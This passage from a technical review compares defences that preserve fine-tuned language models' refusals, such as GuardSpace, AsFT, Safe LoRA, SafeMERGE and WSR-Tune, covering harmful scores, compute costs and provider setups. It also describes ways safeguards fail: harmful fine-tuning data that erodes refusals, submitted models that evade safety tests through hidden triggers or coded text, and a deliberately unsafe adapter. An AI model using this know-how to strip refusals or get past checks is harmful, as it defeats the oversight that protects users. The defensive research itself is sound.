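| AsFT | 4.8 / 74.2 | 5.5 / 77.4 | 4.8 / 36.6 |

All three laboratories found AsFT safer than Safe LoRA, by at most 2.3 points, and slightly or much less accurate. AsFT's accuracy was 74% to 77% in two laboratories but 37% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Their settings may explain the low accuracy. They used a learning rate six times as high as Zhang and colleagues' and adapted five matrices per layer instead of two, so AsFT's penalty may have acted on much larger updates.

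Comparisons of two methods are more trustworthy when the researchers invented neither, because they gain nothing from favouring one. In these comparisons, AsFT is not consistently safer than Safe LoRA when little of the fine-tuning data is harmful, but it was much safer in the only experiment where at least half of the data was harmful.

GuardSpace's lead is harder to judge because neither Kim and colleagues nor *Jailbreak to Protect* tested it. Tuning changed AsFT's harmful score by 12 points on Llama-3-8B. An improvement of that size on Llama-2 would erase GuardSpace's 10.8-point lead over AsFT at 10% contamination, but not its 18.4-point lead at 20%.

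## What each approach needs from the provider

A provider can use a method only if it has the required weights and data and controls the stage where the method is applied. All eight methods in the table need the aligned model's weights. Five also require changes to the training code, and three need the base model.

| Method | Base model | Safety data | Separate safe model | Control of training code | Extra computing |
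|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | No | A few hundred harmful prompts | No | Yes | Matrix decompositions before training, one extra multiplication per adapted matrix during it |
| SaLoRA | No | Harmful prompts with safe answers | No | Yes | Decompositions before each job, one extra multiplication per adapted matrix during it |
| WSR-Tune | No | Harmful prompts with refusals | No | Yes | About 10 minutes before training, some slowdown during it |
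| AsFT | Yes | None | No | Yes | Under 2 minutes before training, but a large slowdown during it in one test |
| SafeGrad | No | About 100 safety examples | No | Yes | Two to four times the GPU memory-time of plain training |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | None | No | No | Under a minute after training |
| Safe Delta | No | Examples for estimating the loss of safety | No | No | Selection and compensation after each job |
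| SafeMERGE | Yes | 100 to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers | Yes, one adapter | No | One short training run beforehand, merging after each job |

Much of the preparation depends only on the aligned model and the safety data, so a provider can do it once and reuse it for every customer. SaLoRA is an exception because it uses the customer's data to set its starting values. When Kim and colleagues tested SaLoRA, they used 256 safety examples and 256 task examples for each setup.

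A hosting service can save memory by keeping one copy of the model and adding each customer's adapter to it. GuardSpace and SaLoRA both subtract the adapter's starting values from the original weights W, which leaves modified weights W′. W′ is the same for every customer with GuardSpace but differs between customers with SaLoRA, so a provider using SaLoRA has to store a full set of weights for each customer or rewrite the total change, S(B\*A\* − BA), as an adapter of up to twice the rank.

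SafeMERGE's safe adapter needs little data. Djuhera and colleagues got the lowest harmful scores on DirectHarm with 1,000 examples for the two Llama models and 500 for the two Qwen models. For Qwen-2, using 2,500 examples instead of 500 raised the safe adapter's harmful score from 6.8% to 9.2%.

### What the methods cost to run

*Jailbreak to Protect* reports GPU time and peak memory for several methods on Nvidia A100 processors. The last column gives the total GPU time for 100 jobs of the same size, calculated from the reported times.

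| Method | Before any job | During each job | After each job | Total for 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | None | 3.9 min, 39 GB | None | 6.6 hours |
| Safety examples mixed in | None | 4.2 min, 39 GB | None | 7.0 hours |
| Lisa | None | 11.4 min, 41 GB | None | 19.0 hours |
| AsFT | 1.7 min, 14 GB | 202.9 min, 119 GB | None | 338 hours |
| Safe LoRA | None | 3.9 min, 39 GB | 0.9 min, 34 GB | 8.0 hours |
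| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 30.0 min, 41 GB | 3.9 min, 39 GB | 0.25 min, 26 GB | 7.5 hours |

Buffer-and-Reinforce takes the longest to prepare, but after 47 jobs it takes less total time than Safe LoRA. These figures exclude safety testing of the finished models.

AsFT took 52 times as long as plain LoRA. Part of the slowdown may come from the order in which the software multiplies the matrices. Computing BA first gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and multiplying that by I − C takes about 69 billion multiplications. With a rank-8 adapter, multiplying I − C by B first takes about 134 million. The software can then compute the same penalty from two 8 by 8 matrices, without forming BA. A provider should therefore check the implementation before rejecting AsFT as too slow.

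For Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues needed 0.0086 seconds to build the fast matrix C and 2.17 seconds to build the exact matrix Ĉ on an Nvidia H100. If those times are for one weight matrix, preparing all 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2 would take about half a second with C and 2 minutes 19 seconds with Ĉ. C is not a true projector, and its speed is a weak reason to prefer it because the provider does this only once for each aligned model. The matrices can stay on disk, and the repair loads them onto the GPU one layer at a time.

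WSR-Tune trains all the weights, so it needs more memory than the adapter methods. When Kim and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with an Nvidia B200, computing the rotations took 9 minutes 31 seconds and 30 GB of memory. Three passes over the data then took 39 minutes 8 seconds and 96 GB. Kim and colleagues give no time for ordinary full fine-tuning, so how much WSR-Tune slows training is unknown. Their adapter version, WSR-LoRA, took about a third of the total time and 55% of the peak memory.

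### A closed fine-tuning service

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI and Mistral as companies that fine-tune their models on customers' data. It assumes that the provider fully controls the training and has its own harmful requests, some with refusals and others with harmful answers. *Jailbreak to Protect* assumes that the provider has 5,000 harmful requests with both kinds of answer and 5,000 harmless requests, but does not know whether the customer's data are harmful. Both papers make these assumptions for their experiments, and they do not show which controls or safety checks any company offers.

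A provider in this position can use any method in the requirements table. It can also refuse to release a model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose a procedure built around that option:

1. Fine-tune on all the customer's data and test the model for safety. If it passes, release it.
2. If it fails, score each training example by how much a training step on it would push the original model from refusing towards complying.
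3. Remove the examples with the highest scores, train again from the original model, and test both safety and task performance.
4. If the new model is still unsafe, remove more examples. If it performs too poorly on the task, remove fewer. After a set number of attempts, reject the request.

Scoring takes about as much compute as one pass over the data. If a job normally takes five passes, a failed attempt followed by scoring and retraining brings the total to about eleven. But if only 5% of jobs fail, average compute per job rises by 6%. One round of filtering was enough in almost all of Hu and colleagues' experiments, and attacks on the final models succeeded less than 6% of the time.

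The provider could also use the same test to decide which models to repair. It would release a model unchanged if it passes, and otherwise repair it instead of filtering its data and training again.

### Whether repair frees the provider from the customer's settings

Nguyen and colleagues note that some defences may work only with certain training settings, and that post-hoc repair gives the provider more control over what it releases. They have no obvious reason to favour this argument, since their own method instead hardens the model before fine-tuning and gives less weight to harmful-looking examples during training. They acknowledge that hardening alone may not withstand many training steps or a high learning rate.

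A provider can repair a model without predicting or restricting the customer's settings, but those settings still affect how much repair the model needs. Hsu and colleagues found that Llama-3 needed a higher learning rate than Llama-2 before harmful examples removed its refusals. They used 0.001 for Llama-3 and 0.00005 for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on the same dataset can therefore leave a model needing much more repair at one learning rate than at another.

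The main objection to repairing the weights is that someone has to choose the strength of the repair and check the result for every customer. Safe LoRA, for example, has no settled threshold. Kim and colleagues used 0.3, while the released code uses 0.5. Hu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with data filters, where customers' datasets vary too much for one fixed threshold and labelling a validation set for each customer is impractical.

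Djuhera and colleagues say providers need to tune SafeMERGE's threshold τ and the customer's share α together. Good values lie within fairly narrow ranges, but trying five thresholds with four shares would still produce 20 models to test.

Testing many versions also makes it easier for an unsafe one to pass by luck. Suppose a provider accepts a harmful score of up to 5% on 250 prompts, and every version's true rate is 8%. Each version has about a 3% chance of passing. If the results were independent, at least one of 20 versions would pass about 49% of the time. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real figure would be lower, but the provider should still test its chosen version on new prompts.

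Constrained training still needs testing, because AsFT has a penalty weight to set, WSR-Tune has a freeze ratio, and either method can fail on unusual data. A failed test takes longer to fix than with repair, because the provider has to train again. In the measurements above, a second attempt would take 203 minutes with AsFT and less than a minute with Safe LoRA. It would take about four minutes with a constraint that trained as fast as plain LoRA, so the advantage of repair depends heavily on which constraint the provider uses.

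### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who fine-tune it decide whether to protect its refusals. Repair requires the least from them. Djuhera and colleagues designed SafeMERGE for people who use standard open-source software and don't want to change their training code. Merging needs no GPU. At rank 8, multiplying Llama-2's 64 adapters by C takes about 9 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. WSR-Tune needs 96 GB, which would not fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

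Some releases do not include a base model. GuardSpace, SaLoRA, WSR-Tune and SafeGrad can work without one. Safe LoRA can instead use a copy of the aligned model that has been trained on harmful examples, but the user has to create this unsafe copy first.

Djuhera and colleagues tried another substitute with Qwen-2. They built the safety subspace once with the base model and once with a model they had trained on 500 safety examples. Most of the resulting projections were the same. They do not specify which model they subtracted in the second version. If it was the ordinary aligned model, a user could build the subspace with only that model and a small safety dataset.

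Developers could make protection easier by publishing the prepared files with the weights. For two attention matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B, a rank-8 safe adapter would take about 8 MB. GuardSpace's projectors for the same matrices would take about 1.1 GB, because each layer needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Buffer-and-Reinforce is less suitable for open release because one of its two adapters makes the model comply with harmful requests. *Jailbreak to Protect* recommends that providers keep that adapter secure.

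These methods can help a cooperative user avoid weakening a model's refusals by accident, but they cannot stop someone who has the weights and wants an unsafe model, because that person can skip the protection or remove it with further training. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find ways around it.

### When the customer writes the training loop

Customers who rent computing infrastructure may write their own training code, including the loss and the update rule. The provider then cannot rely on AsFT's penalty or SafeGrad's filter, because both act inside that code. The safeguards it can still enforce depend on who has the weights.

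If the provider keeps the weights and only runs the customer's instructions, it may still control how the adapter fits into the model. It could build in GuardSpace's P or SaLoRA's S, and the constraint would hold regardless of which loss the customer chose. If the customer has the weights, the provider can check the model only when the customer submits it for hosting.

Hard constraints have an advantage at this final check, because the provider can verify them from the finished weights. An update trained with GuardSpace satisfies

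ΔW(I − P) = 0,

and one trained with SaLoRA satisfies UᵀΔW = 0. AsFT and SafeGrad leave no exact condition of this kind to check.

The provider could also multiply every submitted update by P. This would not change an update that already obeys the constraint. In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs, the retrained update [0, 6] would stay the same, while the freely trained update [4, 3] would become [0, 3]. Customers would therefore have a reason to train under the constraint, because otherwise the multiplication would remove part of what their model had learned. Zhang and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

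The provider finds the update by subtracting its own aligned weights from the submitted ones. This works only if the customer started from the provider's weights. If the customer started from another model, the provider would have to rely on testing the submitted model's behaviour.

An uncooperative customer could submit a model that behaves well on the safety test and badly elsewhere. Hu and colleagues treat the test as fully reliable and exclude attacks that use hidden triggers or coded text to get past it. Rejecting a model also prevents its use only on the provider's own service, since a customer with the weights can run it somewhere else.

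### Using a constraint and a repair together

Buffer-and-Reinforce is the clearest tested combination of the two approaches, and it did better than its repair step alone. It depends on having a strongly unsafe adapter to attach during training. When the researchers trained each of the two prepared adapters on only 100 examples, the unsafe one produced harmful answers to 23.8% of test prompts, and the final model's harmful score was 20.8%. With 500 examples, these figures were 84.1% and 11.0%, and with 5,000 they were 88.2% and 8.4%. *Jailbreak to Protect* notes that the method may become less reliable if future models are harder to jailbreak.

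Kim and colleagues combined WSR-Tune with three other training-time defences: SN-Tune, mixing in safety examples, and SEAL, which keeps the 80% of the customer's examples that seem most compatible with safety. Each cell below shows average jailbreak success, then GSM8K accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| WSR-Tune alone | 6.90 / 38.99 | 1.35 / 49.58 |
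| SN-Tune alone | 27.18 / 38.99 | 28.97 / 48.22 |
| SN-Tune with WSR-Tune | 23.07 / 41.02 | 24.69 / 48.75 |
| Safety examples alone | 13.55 / 38.44 | 5.82 / 46.55 |
| Safety examples with WSR-Tune | 9.53 / 39.27 | 2.93 / 48.60 |
| SEAL alone | 12.75 / 38.89 | 10.28 / 45.19 |
| SEAL with WSR-Tune | 9.71 / 39.13 | 1.00 / 48.67 |

A provider that already uses WSR-Tune would have little reason to add any of the other three defences. Five of the six combinations were less safe than WSR-Tune alone. The exception, SEAL on the larger model, lowered jailbreak success by only 0.35 points and also lowered accuracy by 0.91 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other because adding WSR-Tune improved all three of the other defences.

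The algebra suggests that GuardSpace and Safe LoRA would be compatible. GuardSpace's update has the form ΔW·P, and Safe LoRA multiplies it on the output side. On the sampled harmful prompts X, the repaired update gives

C(ΔW·P)X = CΔW(PX) = 0.

If the null space is exact, the repair therefore preserves GuardSpace's protection.

SafeMERGE would work differently with GuardSpace. In a merged layer, the combined update acts on the sampled prompts as

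[αΔW·P + (1 − α)ΔW_s]X = (1 − α)ΔW_sX.

The customer's update has no effect on those inputs, so only the safe adapter changes the layer's response to them. The adapter could therefore make refusals stronger than in the aligned model without having to overcome changes from the customer's training. But it also changes the inputs to later layers, so GuardSpace's guarantee would no longer carry over from one layer to the next.
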